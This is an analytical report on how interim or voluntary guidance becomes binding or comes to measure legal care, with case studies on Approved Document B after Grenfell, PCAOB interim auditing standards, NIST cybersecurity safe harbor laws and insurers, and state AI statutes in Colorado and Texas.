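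The inquiry wanted the government to overhaul Approved Document B, revise it at least once a year, and write it conservatively enough that people who followed it could be highly confident of meeting the regulations. It also wanted every section to warn that following the guidance might not satisfy the law. These recommendations conflict, because the more reliable the guidance becomes, the more sensible it is for a busy designer to ignore the warning. The CDC's experience with its 2016 guideline, which was labelled voluntary, also suggests that a disclaimer does little by itself.

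### Revising the document after the fire

The government changed the binding rules on cladding fairly quickly but has taken much longer to revise the guidance. At the end of 2018 it banned combustible materials from most parts of the external walls of new high-rise flats. That ban is a regulation, so a designer cannot avoid it by proposing another way to comply.

The government accepted in full the inquiry's seven recommendations about the content and preparation of the guidance. The housing ministry's February 2026 progress report, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (MHCLG), listed all seven as still in progress. In July 2025 the Building Safety Regulator, created after the fire, had appointed six experts to help review building guidance generally. The ministry had expected to consult on Approved Document B that autumn but postponed doing so, saying that it needed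 more discussion with the industry and that ministers needed more time to consider the proposals.

The Building Safety Regulator's *Review of Approved Document B* (2026), open for responses from March 25 to July 1, 2026, proposed new rules on combustible materials in external walls and a requirement for evacuation lifts. In a statement to Parliament, *Approved Document B Consultation* (2026), the government repeated its commitment to keep Approved Document B "under continuous review". MHCLG had planned to publish recommended changes in the last quarter of 2026, more than two years after the inquiry called for revisions at least once a year.

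The *Review of Approved Document B* proposes a threshold for combustible structural elements, such as a timber frame, above which designers should not apply the guidance. Small firms, which mainly put up ordinary buildings, would keep most of the guidance's benefit, while designers of unusual buildings would have to make a separate argument for their safety. A threshold is also easier to apply than a general warning, because a designer or inspector can check whether a building exceeds it. But the regulator has to set the threshold correctly and adjust it as construction changes.

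That depends on having enough staff to keep revising. The Building Safety Regulator told people responding to the consultation that it might not have the time and resources to include all their feedback in the next edition, and might use the rest in a later one. Until then, courts will continue to consult the existing text under section 7.

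## Interim auditing standards that lasted two decades

In April 2003 a new American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), adopted the accounting profession's existing auditing standards "on an initial, transitional basis". Some of them are still in force. The case shows how long a text labeled interim can last, but not how advice becomes binding, because these standards were binding from the first day.

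### Why the Board adopted the profession's standards

An auditor is an outside accountant who checks whether a company's financial statements can be trusted. Until 2003, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional association, wrote the standards for this work. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and gave it the job. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the Board, had until April 26, 2003 to decide whether the Board was ready to operate. The Board's members had taken office only that January.

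The Board needed some standards by then because SEC staff would not accept an audit report unless it stated that the auditor had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The Act let the Board adopt existing professional standards without the usual rulemaking, but only before the SEC made its decision. In March 2003 the SEC's acting chief accountant wrote that any later standard would need full rulemaking by both bodies, and that some drafts the AICPA was still working on would miss the cutoff.

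The Board adopted the old standards on April 16. In its release, which the AICPA (2004) reprinted in its collection of professional standards, the Board said it wanted "continuity and certainty" while it reviewed them. It had not decided whether any of them should be permanent. It promised to set a schedule for reviewing each standard and then keep, modify or repeal it, but did not say when it would finish.

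### Binding from the first day

Rule 3200T required auditors of public companies to comply with generally accepted auditing standards "as in existence on April 16, 2003". Four similar rules covered quality control, ethics, independence and attestation (reporting on claims other than the financial statements). In an April 25 order, the SEC (2003) approved all five and said they would remain in effect until the Board or the SEC modified or replaced them.

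The word "interim" described the Board's plans for the standards and did not weaken an auditor's duty to follow them. An auditor who ignored an interim standard could face disciplinary proceedings. McDonough (2003), in *Testimony Concerning the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, told senators that penalties would range from fines and extra training to the loss of a firm's registration, without which it could not audit public companies.

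The fixed date worked like the imagined insurance policy that names version 1.0 of some guidance. The AICPA kept updating its standards for audits of private companies, but those updates did not apply to audits of public companies. The Board had a good reason to fix the date. Congress had just taken standard-setting away from the profession, and a rule that referred to the AICPA's standards "as amended from time to time" would have let the profession keep writing the rules for public company audits. But fixing the date also meant that the text could change only when the Board or the SEC acted.

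### What the Board replaced, and when

In 2004 the Board added the words "to the extent not superseded or amended by the Board" to each of the five rules, which made clear that it could replace the old standards piece by piece. It started with subjects that Congress had assigned to it, such as the records auditors must keep and audits of a company's internal financial controls. It later issued standards on subjects such as planning an audit, supervising staff and evaluating the results.

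In 2015 the Board reorganized its rulebook under a single numbering system. The interim standard on due professional care, for example, changed from AU section 230 to AS 1015, but its requirements stayed the same. Readers could no longer tell from a standard's number whether the Board had written it or adopted it as an interim standard.

When Gary Gensler became chair of the SEC in 2021, 42 of the 49 interim standards were still in use, according to the *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules* he delivered in August 2024. The Board had fully retired only seven in about 18 years, though it had amended parts of some of the others.

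Replacement sped up after that. The dates below come mostly from the 2025 agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, and Rulemaking Projects*.

| Subject | Board adopted | SEC approved | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by other audit firms | June 2022 | August 2022 | Fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2024 |
| Confirmation (checking balances directly with banks and customers) | September 2023 | December 2023 | Fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025 |
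| General responsibilities of the auditor (AS 1000) | May 2024 | August 2024 | Fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024 |
| Audit firms' quality control (QC 1000) | May 2024 | September 2024 | December 15, 2026, after a one-year delay |

AS 1000 replaced four interim standards that the Board called foundational. They covered the auditor's responsibilities, independence, training and due professional care. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) describes the project as reaffirming the old principles while removing outdated language. The Board also cut the time an auditor has to complete the audit file from 45 days to 14, and gave smaller firms an extra year to adopt the new limit.

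The fiscal year under audit determines whether AS 1000 applies, which helps settle some of the questions in negligence cases about which version of the standards an auditor had to follow. An auditor who examined a company's 2024 accounts in early 2025 still worked under the foundational standards from 2003, although the SEC had approved their replacement in August 2024.

QC 1000, which covers how an audit firm manages the quality of its own work, took longer. The Board published a first discussion paper in 2019, a proposal in 2022 and a final standard in 2024, which was supposed to take effect in December 2025. In August of that year, the PCAOB (2025) postponed it for a year and kept the old standards in force in the meantime. According to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Seeks to Postpone QC 1000* (2025), the Board said some firms faced potentially "insurmountable" difficulties in meeting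 the original date.

In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) eased QC 1000 before any firm had to comply with it. Among other changes, it dropped a requirement for an external quality control function and a requirement that firms design a quality system even if they did no relevant audits. The SEC approved the changes on November 2. The interim quality control standards were still binding in early December 2026, more than 23 years after the Board adopted them, and were due to be repealed on December 15.

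Other interim standards have no end date. In November 2026, the agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* included projects on four subjects that interim standards still govern:

- fraud
- illegal acts by clients
- "going concern", or whether a company can stay in business
- ethics and independence

Only the last had a target date, with staff preparing a proposal for the first quarter of 2027. The 2025 agenda also included interim standards on inventories, internal audit, attestation and events after the balance sheet date. Those projects are not on the 2026 agenda, and the Board does not list them as recently completed.

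### Why the standards lasted

A shortage of staff explains fairly well why the interim standards stayed in place for the first few years, but not why they lasted two decades. In September 2003 the Board had 84 full-time professional staff, who were simultaneously registering audit firms, starting inspections and writing disciplinary rules. McDonough told senators that the Act had set the Board's first standard-setting agenda, so a general review of the old standards had to wait.

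Procedure is a better explanation, but only a partial one. The Board adopted all the interim standards in one day under a special power that soon expired. To replace one, it must publish a proposal, consider comments and adopt a final text, and the SEC must then publish that text for comment and approve it. AS 1000 took about 17 months from proposal to approval. At that rate, replacing 42 standards one at a time would take nearly 60 years. But the Board can work on several projects at once and can replace several standards in one project, as it did when AS 1000 replaced four, so procedure alone does not explain why the Board retired only seven in 18 years.

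The procedure mattered so much because the interim standards had no expiry date. If the Board did nothing, the standards stayed in force, and nobody had to defend that outcome. The Administrative Conference's idea of giving each draft policy a date for automatic adoption or withdrawal would have forced a decision. But automatic withdrawal would have been reckless here, because it would have left public companies' auditors without auditing standards.

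The audit firms' reliance on the old text is harder to measure. It clearly helped prolong the quality control standards, since firms' difficulties led the Board to delay QC 1000. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard* reports that the later changes also followed criticism from firms. But by then the standards had lasted more than twenty years. During that time, firms that also audited private companies had been adapting to the AICPA's revisions, which suggests they could cope with newer standards when someone issued them.

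The broad principles in the old standards may have been good enough, since an instruction to be independent and skeptical does not become outdated quickly, and the Board largely kept them in AS 1000. More specific standards became outdated sooner. The AICPA wrote the one on going concern in 1989, and Gensler complained that nobody had updated it for later changes in accounting requirements. Williams, who chaired the PCAOB at the time, said in *Chair Williams’ Statement on Adoption of New Standard* that the interim standards under review had not changed significantly in at least 20 years. Both officials were promoting their own reforms, so they had reason to make the old texts sound bad. The AICPA had no such motive for revising its own work, so its revisions are better evidence that the 2003 versions needed changing.

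Changes of leadership have also delayed revisions, and each abandoned revision keeps the interim text in force for a few more years. In May 2026 the Board's new leaders dropped almost all of its pending projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In June 2023 the Board had proposed a replacement for the standard on illegal acts. By November 2026 the subject was back on the agenda, but staff were only "developing a project plan".

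### Auditing standards as a measure of care

Investors who lose money because a company's accounts were false may sue its auditor, and the auditing standards are an obvious measure of the care the auditor owed. The interim standard on due professional care required "the degree of skill commonly possessed" by other auditors, used with "reasonable care and diligence". This is very close to the test a court would apply in a negligence case anyway, so it gives the court little help. The detailed standards are more useful to a plaintiff because, for example, if one requires auditors to check balances directly with a company's customers, an expert can point out that the auditor did not write to them.

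The AICPA framework that the Board adopted also gave some force to texts that ranked below the standards. Auditors had to "be aware of and consider" the AICPA's interpretive guidance, and those who did not follow it had to be ready to explain how they had met the underlying standard. A British employer who departs from an approved code is in a similar position, although the American framework does not specify what a court should conclude from a poor explanation.

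Following the standards, like following other binding rules, is good evidence of care but should not decide the case. The standards also require the auditor to evaluate whether the financial statements are "presented fairly, in all material respects", a requirement that no list of procedures can satisfy.

Suppose a company has lent most of its cash to a business that its president secretly controls and that cannot repay the loan. The auditor completes every listed step by confirming that the loan exists, checking the amount and filing the paperwork, but investors who read the accounts would still think the company had money it will never recover. An auditor who knew this and approved the accounts could hardly use the completed steps as proof of care, because the standards also required a judgment about the accounts as a whole.

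The introduction to AS 1000 describes the auditor's responsibility to protect investors. According to *Chair Williams’ Statement on New Standard on General Responsibilities of the Auditor*, the Board revised the proposed introduction to clarify that it created no new legal obligation. Without that change, a plaintiff might have cited the introduction as the source of a broader duty to investors.

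### How auditing turns a text into a checklist

Inspectors usually arrive after an audit is over and have to judge it largely from the file. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore directed the Board to make firms keep audit records for at least seven years, in enough detail to support their conclusions. Auditors must record what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. These requirements are sensible because auditors may notice weak reasoning when they write it down, and colleagues can review written conclusions.

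Some parts of a good audit leave much better records than others. Under AS 1000, a firm must complete its file within 14 days, and an inspector can check the date. The Board had good reasons for shortening the deadline, including that it leaves less time for anyone to alter the file improperly. Professional skepticism, which the old standard described as "a questioning mind", is much harder to verify. An auditor who doubted a manager's explanation and one who merely wrote that it seemed reasonable may leave similar notes.

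The interim quality control standards treated competence similarly. Firms that belonged to a particular AICPA section had to ensure that their professionals completed at least 20 hours of continuing education a year and 120 hours every three years. A firm can prove that its staff attended courses far more easily than it can prove that they would recognize a fraud. If inspectors or plaintiffs' lawyers may later examine the firm's records, it has a strong incentive to spend its time on whatever produces proof, even when another hour of questioning the client would improve the audit.

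The Board knew that inspectors would miss problems if they looked only at paperwork. McDonough said its inspectors would also look at the messages a firm's leaders sent and the behavior the firm rewarded with pay and promotion. This is a better way to learn whether a firm values careful work, but it takes more judgment than checking a date, and two inspectors may disagree.

An auditor who checks an AI developer's safety case against interim guidance would have the same problem. The auditor could easily confirm that the developer ran the recommended tests, recorded the results and updated the document on time, but would find it much harder to decide whether the results support the claim that the system is safe. If the guidance listed the tests in detail but included little on how to judge the argument, the auditor could find full compliance even though the argument was weak.

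## Cybersecurity frameworks, safe harbor laws and insurers

The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began as voluntary advice, whereas auditors had to follow the interim auditing standards from the day the Board adopted them. The framework gained legal weight when states began to offer companies that followed it protection from lawsuits over stolen data. Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018 and, unlike the Board, set a deadline for companies to move to each new version of the framework. Cyber insurers also turned security advice into obligations for their customers through application forms and policy terms.

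### Outcomes without instructions

In February 2013 President Obama directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for the country's critical infrastructure, and NIST published it a year later. It grouped existing good practice under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST (2024) published version 2.0, which is for organizations of every kind, on February 26, 2024. It adds a sixth function, govern, which covers strategy, responsibilities and oversight.

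The framework divides each function into outcomes, such as controlling who can access a system. NIST warns that the outcomes "are not a checklist of actions to perform" and refers readers to other documents for methods. A company using the framework writes a "Current Profile" of the outcomes it already achieves and a "Target Profile" of those it has chosen to aim for, then works on the target outcomes it has not yet achieved.

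This lets a dentist's office and a bank use the same document, but it makes compliance hard to prove. Suppose an online retailer with 300 employees gives 12 of them full administrative access to its customer database. Under the framework, the retailer should manage access, but there is no set limit on the number of administrators. After a breach, the retailer's expert could argue that 12 was reasonable, and the customers' expert that three would have been enough.

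### Regulators and courts after a breach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brings cases against companies that protect personal data badly. Companies often asked whether following the framework would satisfy the FTC. In 2016 its staff replied that there was "really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework'", because the framework had no specific requirements.

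The same article nevertheless matched the agency's past cases to the framework's functions. The FTC had alleged that Twitter gave almost all its employees administrative control of its system, which the staff placed under "protect", and that the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's had no system for detecting intruders, which they placed under "detect". The FTC had been settling such cases since 2001, long before the framework existed, so the staff were drawing a comparison, not describing a rule they had applied. Still, a company lawyer who read the article would have had good reason to recommend the framework.

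Other officials gave published standards a more direct role. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026), a comparison of state laws, credits Kamala Harris with starting the movement toward safe harbors. In February 2016, as California's attorney general, she recommended "a recognized set of industry security controls" as the way to show reasonable security. Since January 2021, a federal law has offered health care organizations shorter audits and lower fines if they had followed recognized security practices for at least a year before a breach.

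None of this is a court ruling on what reasonable care requires. The FTC cases settled, so no judge decided whether the allegations were true. Private suits often settle too. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) lists three large cases from 2024, against Google's parent company, a hospital network and a genetic testing service, that each settled for between $30 million and $350 million. If a case went to trial, the reasoning in the South Carolina playground case would probably let an expert present the framework as evidence of reasonable care. That is an inference from ordinary negligence law, not a court's holding about the framework.

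### Who qualifies under Ohio's law

Ohio's Data Protection Act grew out of a 2012 breach at the insurer Nationwide that exposed millions of records. Regulators and state attorneys general investigated for five years, and during the settlement talks nobody could define "reasonable security." Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, asked a group of private-sector experts which practices companies should follow and how to get companies to adopt them. The group recommended rewarding companies that adopted the practices, and the act took effect on November 2, 2018.

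Almost any business or nonprofit that handles personal information, including banks and universities, can qualify for Ohio's safe harbor. To qualify, the Ohio Revised Code chapter *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* requires a company to "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security program. The program must suit the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. It must also "reasonably conform" to a framework listed in the statute, such as the NIST framework, the Center for Internet Security's controls or the international ISO 27000 standards. Companies subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for health care or finance, can rely on those rules instead.

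A company that proves all this has an affirmative defense to tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that poor security controls led to a data breach. The defense can defeat the claim entirely. It applies to claims under Ohio law or in Ohio's courts, but Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* notes that it does not cover breach of contract or violations of other statutes. The attorney general can still take enforcement action, according to Curtiss.

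The defense covers only the kinds of data that the company's program protects. Weisbrodt's *Sub. S.B. 220*, the legislature's official analysis, gives the example of a database with people's addresses, birthdates and driver's license numbers but no names. These data are not "personal information" under the act, although someone could use them to identify a person. A company whose program protected only personal information would have no defense if hackers stole that database.

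The Ohio legislature meant the act only to protect companies that conform to a security framework. According to Weisbrodt, the act does not create a minimum standard and cannot be read as imposing liability on companies that do not conform. Maine's malpractice project had a similar aim, but Maine also barred patients from introducing the project's guidelines as evidence. Ohio has no such ban on security frameworks, so a customer could still offer the NIST framework as ordinary evidence that a company was careless.

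Hunton Andrews Kurth predicted that companies would struggle to prove the defense because many of the frameworks contain generalities and tend to lack a formal certification process. A company's duty to comply with its own program may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose the retailer's program requires managers to close former employees' accounts within a day, and a hacker gets in through an account that someone forgot to close. The customers can argue that the breach proves the retailer did not comply. If one lapse is enough to lose the defense, companies will be unable to use it in many of the cases where they need it.

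Ray (2022), in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security*, is more hopeful. Ray argues that the act in effect defines reasonable security as a process of assessing and managing risk, at least for companies that want the defense. In Ray's view, this gives them more specific guidance while leaving room for judgment. A court that agreed could forgive one open account in a well-run program. But it would have to examine how well the company ran the program, which is much of what the parties would have argued about in an ordinary negligence trial.

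### A year to adopt version 2.0

Ohio's act refers to the "current version" of the NIST framework. When NIST publishes a "final revision", a company must reasonably conform to it within one year of its printed publication date.

NIST (2023) released a draft of version 2.0 on August 8, 2023, but the one-year period for adopting the new version began only with the final text. That text is dated February 26, 2024, so companies had until February 26, 2025 to adopt it. The table covers a company that met the act's other requirements and relied only on the NIST framework.

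| Date of breach | Version the company followed | Ohio defense |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Previous version | Available, because 2.0 was only a draft |
| December 2024 | Previous version | Available, because the year had not ended |
| March 2025 | Previous version | Not available |
| March 2025 | Version 2.0 | Available |

The table also assumes that a court would assess the program as it stood on the day of the breach. This is the natural reading, but the act does not specify a date. If hackers entered a company's network in January 2025 and were still copying files in April, the two sides could reasonably disagree about which version counted.

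For many companies the change to 2.0 was probably modest. NIST expanded governance from a category within the "identify" function into its own function and gave more attention to suppliers. A company with a sound program might have needed mostly new documents. A year to adopt a revision could be much too short if companies had to replace their equipment, and too long if the old version contained a dangerous mistake.

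The act still lists the "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity", a title that NIST dropped with version 2.0. A company that missed the deadline could argue that the last version under the old title is still the current version of the framework named in the act. This argument is weak because NIST presents 2.0 as the same framework under a new name, but a legislature could rule it out by including any successor document.

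Companies that combine several frameworks may get more time. If the publishers revise two or more of them, the company has one year from the latest publication date to adopt all the revisions. Suppose a company had combined the NIST framework with another framework revised in January 2025. Read literally, the act would have given the company until January 2026 to adopt version 2.0 of the NIST framework, nearly two years after NIST published it.

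The clause prevents most of the freezing that would occur if a statute named one fixed version, but it depends on the publisher to revise the text. Nextgov's *NIST debuts the finalized update to its Cybersecurity Framework* (2024) reports that NIST asked the public for ideas in early 2022, about three years before Ohio's deadline. If NIST had never finished the update, the old version would have stayed current and companies could have relied on it indefinitely.

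### What other states changed

Connecticut's 2021 law gives companies only six months to adopt a revised framework. For version 2.0 the period ended in late August 2024, so a company that still followed the old version that December would have kept its protection in Ohio but lost it in Connecticut. Connecticut's protection is much narrower than Ohio's, because it covers only punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The law also excludes gross negligence and willful misconduct. Since courts usually reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct, this exception removes much of the protection. Curtiss doubts that such a limited benefit will persuade companies to meet the six-month deadline.

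Utah's law, also from 2021, is more generous. A company need only "reasonably" comply with its own program, which would help the retailer that left one account open. When the government amends a regulation that the program relies on, the company has a reasonable time to adapt, depending on the risk, the cost and other relevant factors. A court could therefore require a fast response to an urgent correction and allow years for a minor one, so a company could not be sure in advance how long it had.

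Utah withholds the defense from a company that had actual notice of a threat, did not act within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach from that threat. Companies using the NIST framework write down the gaps between their current and target profiles, and an honest list could help customers prove that a company knew about a danger. A court might not treat the list as notice, because a gap in a program isn't quite the same as a threat, but a cautious lawyer could still advise the company to write a vaguer list.

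In 2023 Iowa tried to replace judgment about the size of a company's cybersecurity program with a calculation. A program is large enough if it costs at least as much to run as the company's "maximum probable loss", which is the possible damage multiplied by its probability. If a breach has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million in damage, the figure is $5 million. Quinn Emanuel concludes that a company expecting losses of $5 million must spend at least that much on security, and thinks few companies will find this worthwhile.

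But Curtiss notes that the calculation is circular, because better security lowers the probability of a breach. If a $2 million program cut that probability to 2 percent, the probable loss would fall to $1 million and the program would easily qualify. The result depends on whether the company estimates the probability with or without the program. The formula also compares total spending with total risk, not what each precaution achieves, so a company could satisfy it by spending a great deal on the wrong things.

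Texas's 2025 law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees. *Texas Enacts Liability Shield From Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (Lazzarotti and Baggett, 2025) quotes a provision that requires the company to show that it had a qualifying program "at the time of the breach". This settles one of the questions Ohio left open. Like Connecticut's law, the Texas law blocks only punitive damages.

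Tennessee's 2024 law protects private companies whether or not they have a security program or follow a framework. They are liable in a class action over a cybersecurity event only if they were grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct. Nebraska has had a similar rule since September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure*. These laws don't turn guidance into a legal standard or keep it from changing, but they also don't reward a company for improving its security. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe harbor bills in 2024.

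### No reported success in court

Ohio's defense has not succeeded in any reported case. In January 2026 Curtiss described the law as untested in court, but based this on a 2022 interview with State Senator Bob Hackett, one of the bill's sponsors. Quinn Emanuel's September 2025 survey doesn't cite a successful case either. A trial judge may have applied the defense without publishing an opinion, and companies may have used it to negotiate smaller settlements.

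Hackett suggested that the law was probably discouraging some people from suing. The legislature had expected this effect, and it is plausible, but nobody can count suits that were never brought. Maine's malpractice defense also went almost unused, partly because it discouraged people from suing.

The law has not stopped these suits entirely. In the *Dimarco v Union Home Mortgage complaint* (2025), an Ohio resident brought a class action in federal court against an Ohio mortgage company after a data breach. If such a suit includes a negligence claim under Ohio law, the company can raise the defense in federal court, but it would have to produce its security program and show that it had followed the program.

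### How insurers turn advice into conditions

An insurer selling a cyber policy has to decide whether to accept a company and how much to charge it, often on the basis of an application form. Broad outcomes are hard to put on a form, so insurers ask about particular controls. Rough Notes' *Underwriting Requirements in the New Era of Cyber Risk*, from an insurance trade magazine, describes typical "must have" controls:

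- multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password
- frequent backups in protected storage
- disabling or protecting a Windows remote access tool that ransomware gangs often exploit
- no operating systems that their makers have stopped supporting

The NIST framework lets a company decide how to control access, but an insurer may refuse to cover a company without multi-factor authentication, even if the company has another good method.

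Insurance pricing adds to the pressure. The 2019 paper *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* explains that insurers' formulas lower the premium when an applicant reports having certain controls, which also tempts applicants to exaggerate. The paper models the problem as a game in which the company chooses what to report and the insurer can check the answer after a claim. Checking only after a claim is cheaper than inspecting every applicant, but a company with bad security may go years before anyone discovers that its answers were false.

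### Travelers and the false answer

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to Travelers for a cyber policy in early 2022. Its chief executive signed forms stating that the company used multi-factor authentication for administrative access. The policy took effect on April 4, and ransomware hit the company in May. Reed Smith (2022) puts the policy's value at $1 million.

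Travelers investigated the claim and alleged that the manufacturer had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on its server or anything else. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers sued on July 6 to rescind the policy, which would cancel it as though it had never existed. Travelers argued that it would not have issued the policy if it had known how the manufacturer used multi-factor authentication. It had an obvious reason to care about the manufacturer's answer on this point, because the manufacturer had told it about an earlier attack, in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password.

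The two sides settled within two months. On August 26 they jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start (Insurance Journal, 2022), and each agreed to pay its own costs. No judge decided whether the manufacturer's answer was false or whether Travelers was entitled to rescind. The case therefore sets no precedent, but it shows other companies that an insurer might try to rescind a policy.

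Rescission can be harsher than negligence law because it does not depend on causation. On Travelers' theory, one false answer about a control can void the whole policy, including cover for losses that the control would not have prevented. The settlement also barred claims on the policy by "any person or entity". If a manufacturer in this position owed money to customers whose data had been stolen, those customers could no longer collect it from the insurer.

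### Whether insurers improve security

For about two decades insurers had limited power to demand better security. Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, argues that applicants and brokers sought insurers with the lowest standards and prices, so a well-informed insurer that asked for more could not use its expertise. Ransomware changed this by making it expensive for insurers to misjudge risk, and Woods expects those that can judge it accurately to push their customers toward better security. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, also treat the market as a limit on what insurers can achieve.

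Researchers can study insurers' influence by comparing their forms with published standards, as Adriko and Nurse do for the NIST framework, ISO 27001 and the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme. This comparison can show which recommendations insurers have adopted and which they ignore, but it cannot establish that insurance makes anyone safer. Researchers would also need to know whether applicants' answers are true and whether companies with good answers lose less money.

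Insurers have not always had this information. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), which drew on interviews with underwriters, suggests that the information they usually received about applicants was too general for them to understand the risk. One specialist thought it would be more useful to know how well a company's controls worked than to know only that it had them. These interviews took place before insurers tightened their requirements in response to ransomware, so current underwriters may know more. But they still can't learn from a yes-or-no question about multi-factor authentication whether employees have found a way around it.

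There is therefore better evidence for standardization than for improved security. Insurance Journal reported in 2022 that most insurers had come to require multi-factor authentication. That requirement probably prevented some attacks, since attackers often use stolen passwords, but the studies do not measure how many. Stricter requirements can also leave the companies with the weakest security uninsured, and so outside insurers' influence.

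Insurers can change their questions much faster than NIST can revise its framework. The Travelers policy ran for one year, so the insurer could have asked new questions at renewal. Many insurers added ransomware questionnaires to their ordinary forms, and an insurer of AI developers could do the same after a new kind of accident. But insurers do not always act quickly. In Woods's account, they kept their low standards until ransomware losses forced them to change.

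Insurers' requirements can also affect companies that have no insurance. If most insured companies use multi-factor authentication, an injured customer of an uninsured company can cite that practice as the custom of the trade, even if the NIST framework leaves the choice to the company.

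## AI statutes that refer to voluntary standards

Ohio's data protection law rewards companies for following NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and state legislators have tried similar ideas with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the AI framework in January 2023 on instructions from Congress, but following it is voluntary. It groups its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and, like the cybersecurity framework, describes outcomes rather than methods. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

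### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of certain AI systems, and the businesses that use them (deployers), to "use reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This occurs when an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. The bill covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters.

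A deployer also needed a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" factors such as the deployer's size, the sensitivity of its data, and the guidance in "the latest version" of NIST's AI framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Under this wording, a program could presumably depart from NIST's advice and still be reasonable.

If the attorney general sued a company that had complied with the relevant section of the act and the attorney general's rules, the court had to presume that the company had used reasonable care. For developers, that section dealt mostly with documentation and did not mention NIST. For deployers, it included the risk management program, so the NIST framework affected the presumption indirectly. Suppose a bank's lending model unlawfully turned down too many older applicants. If the bank had a sound program, had assessed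 the model every year and had given customers the required notices, the attorney general would have had to prove that the bank had not used reasonable care.

The affirmative defense depended more directly on a risk management framework. According to Plural's *SB24-205*, a summary of the act, it protected anyone who complied with a designated framework and took specified steps to discover and correct violations.

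None of these provisions took effect. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that keeps the 2024 act from taking effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the Colorado AI Act and dropped its duty of care, its presumption, its defense and all its references to NIST. The new act requires developers to document their systems' uses and limits. Deployers must notify people, keep records for three years and offer human review of adverse decisions "to the extent commercially reasonable". Complying with the act "does not constitute a defense" to breaking any other law, and the act does not affect existing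 product liability claims. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Before the repeal, Fryc argued that frameworks like NIST's were becoming "de facto legal requirements". His clearest example of a state that required companies to take them into account was Colorado, so the repeal weakens his argument. A plaintiff in Colorado can still offer NIST's framework as ordinary evidence of reasonable care, but a deployer that built its program around the framework gets no statutory protection for doing so.

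### The Texas defense

Texas has a defense, although it is narrower than it first appears. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as deploying a system to encourage suicide or using one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure.

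A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through internal review. Internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognized risk management framework.

Fryc describes this as an affirmative defense for companies that comply with NIST's framework. The text also requires the company to discover the violation, and the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads it the same way in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*. A company that fully followed the profile but first learned of a violation from the attorney general would not qualify. It might not need the defense, because it would have 60 days to cure the violation and avoid a suit. For most companies, that right is probably more valuable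 than the defense.

The law also creates "a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter". The presumption has no conditions, so a company can benefit from it without following any framework. But the chapter's bans that apply to private companies mostly depend on intent, and none imposes a general duty of reasonable care, so it is hard to see what the presumption adds.

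These provisions are of little use in a negligence suit. The defense applies only in an action by the attorney general under the same section. If a chatbot contributed to someone's death, the family would sue under ordinary tort law, and the company could offer its compliance with the profile only as evidence. The chapter also does not authorize private suits, which should prevent the family from using a violation to establish negligence per se.

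### Disclosure in California and New York

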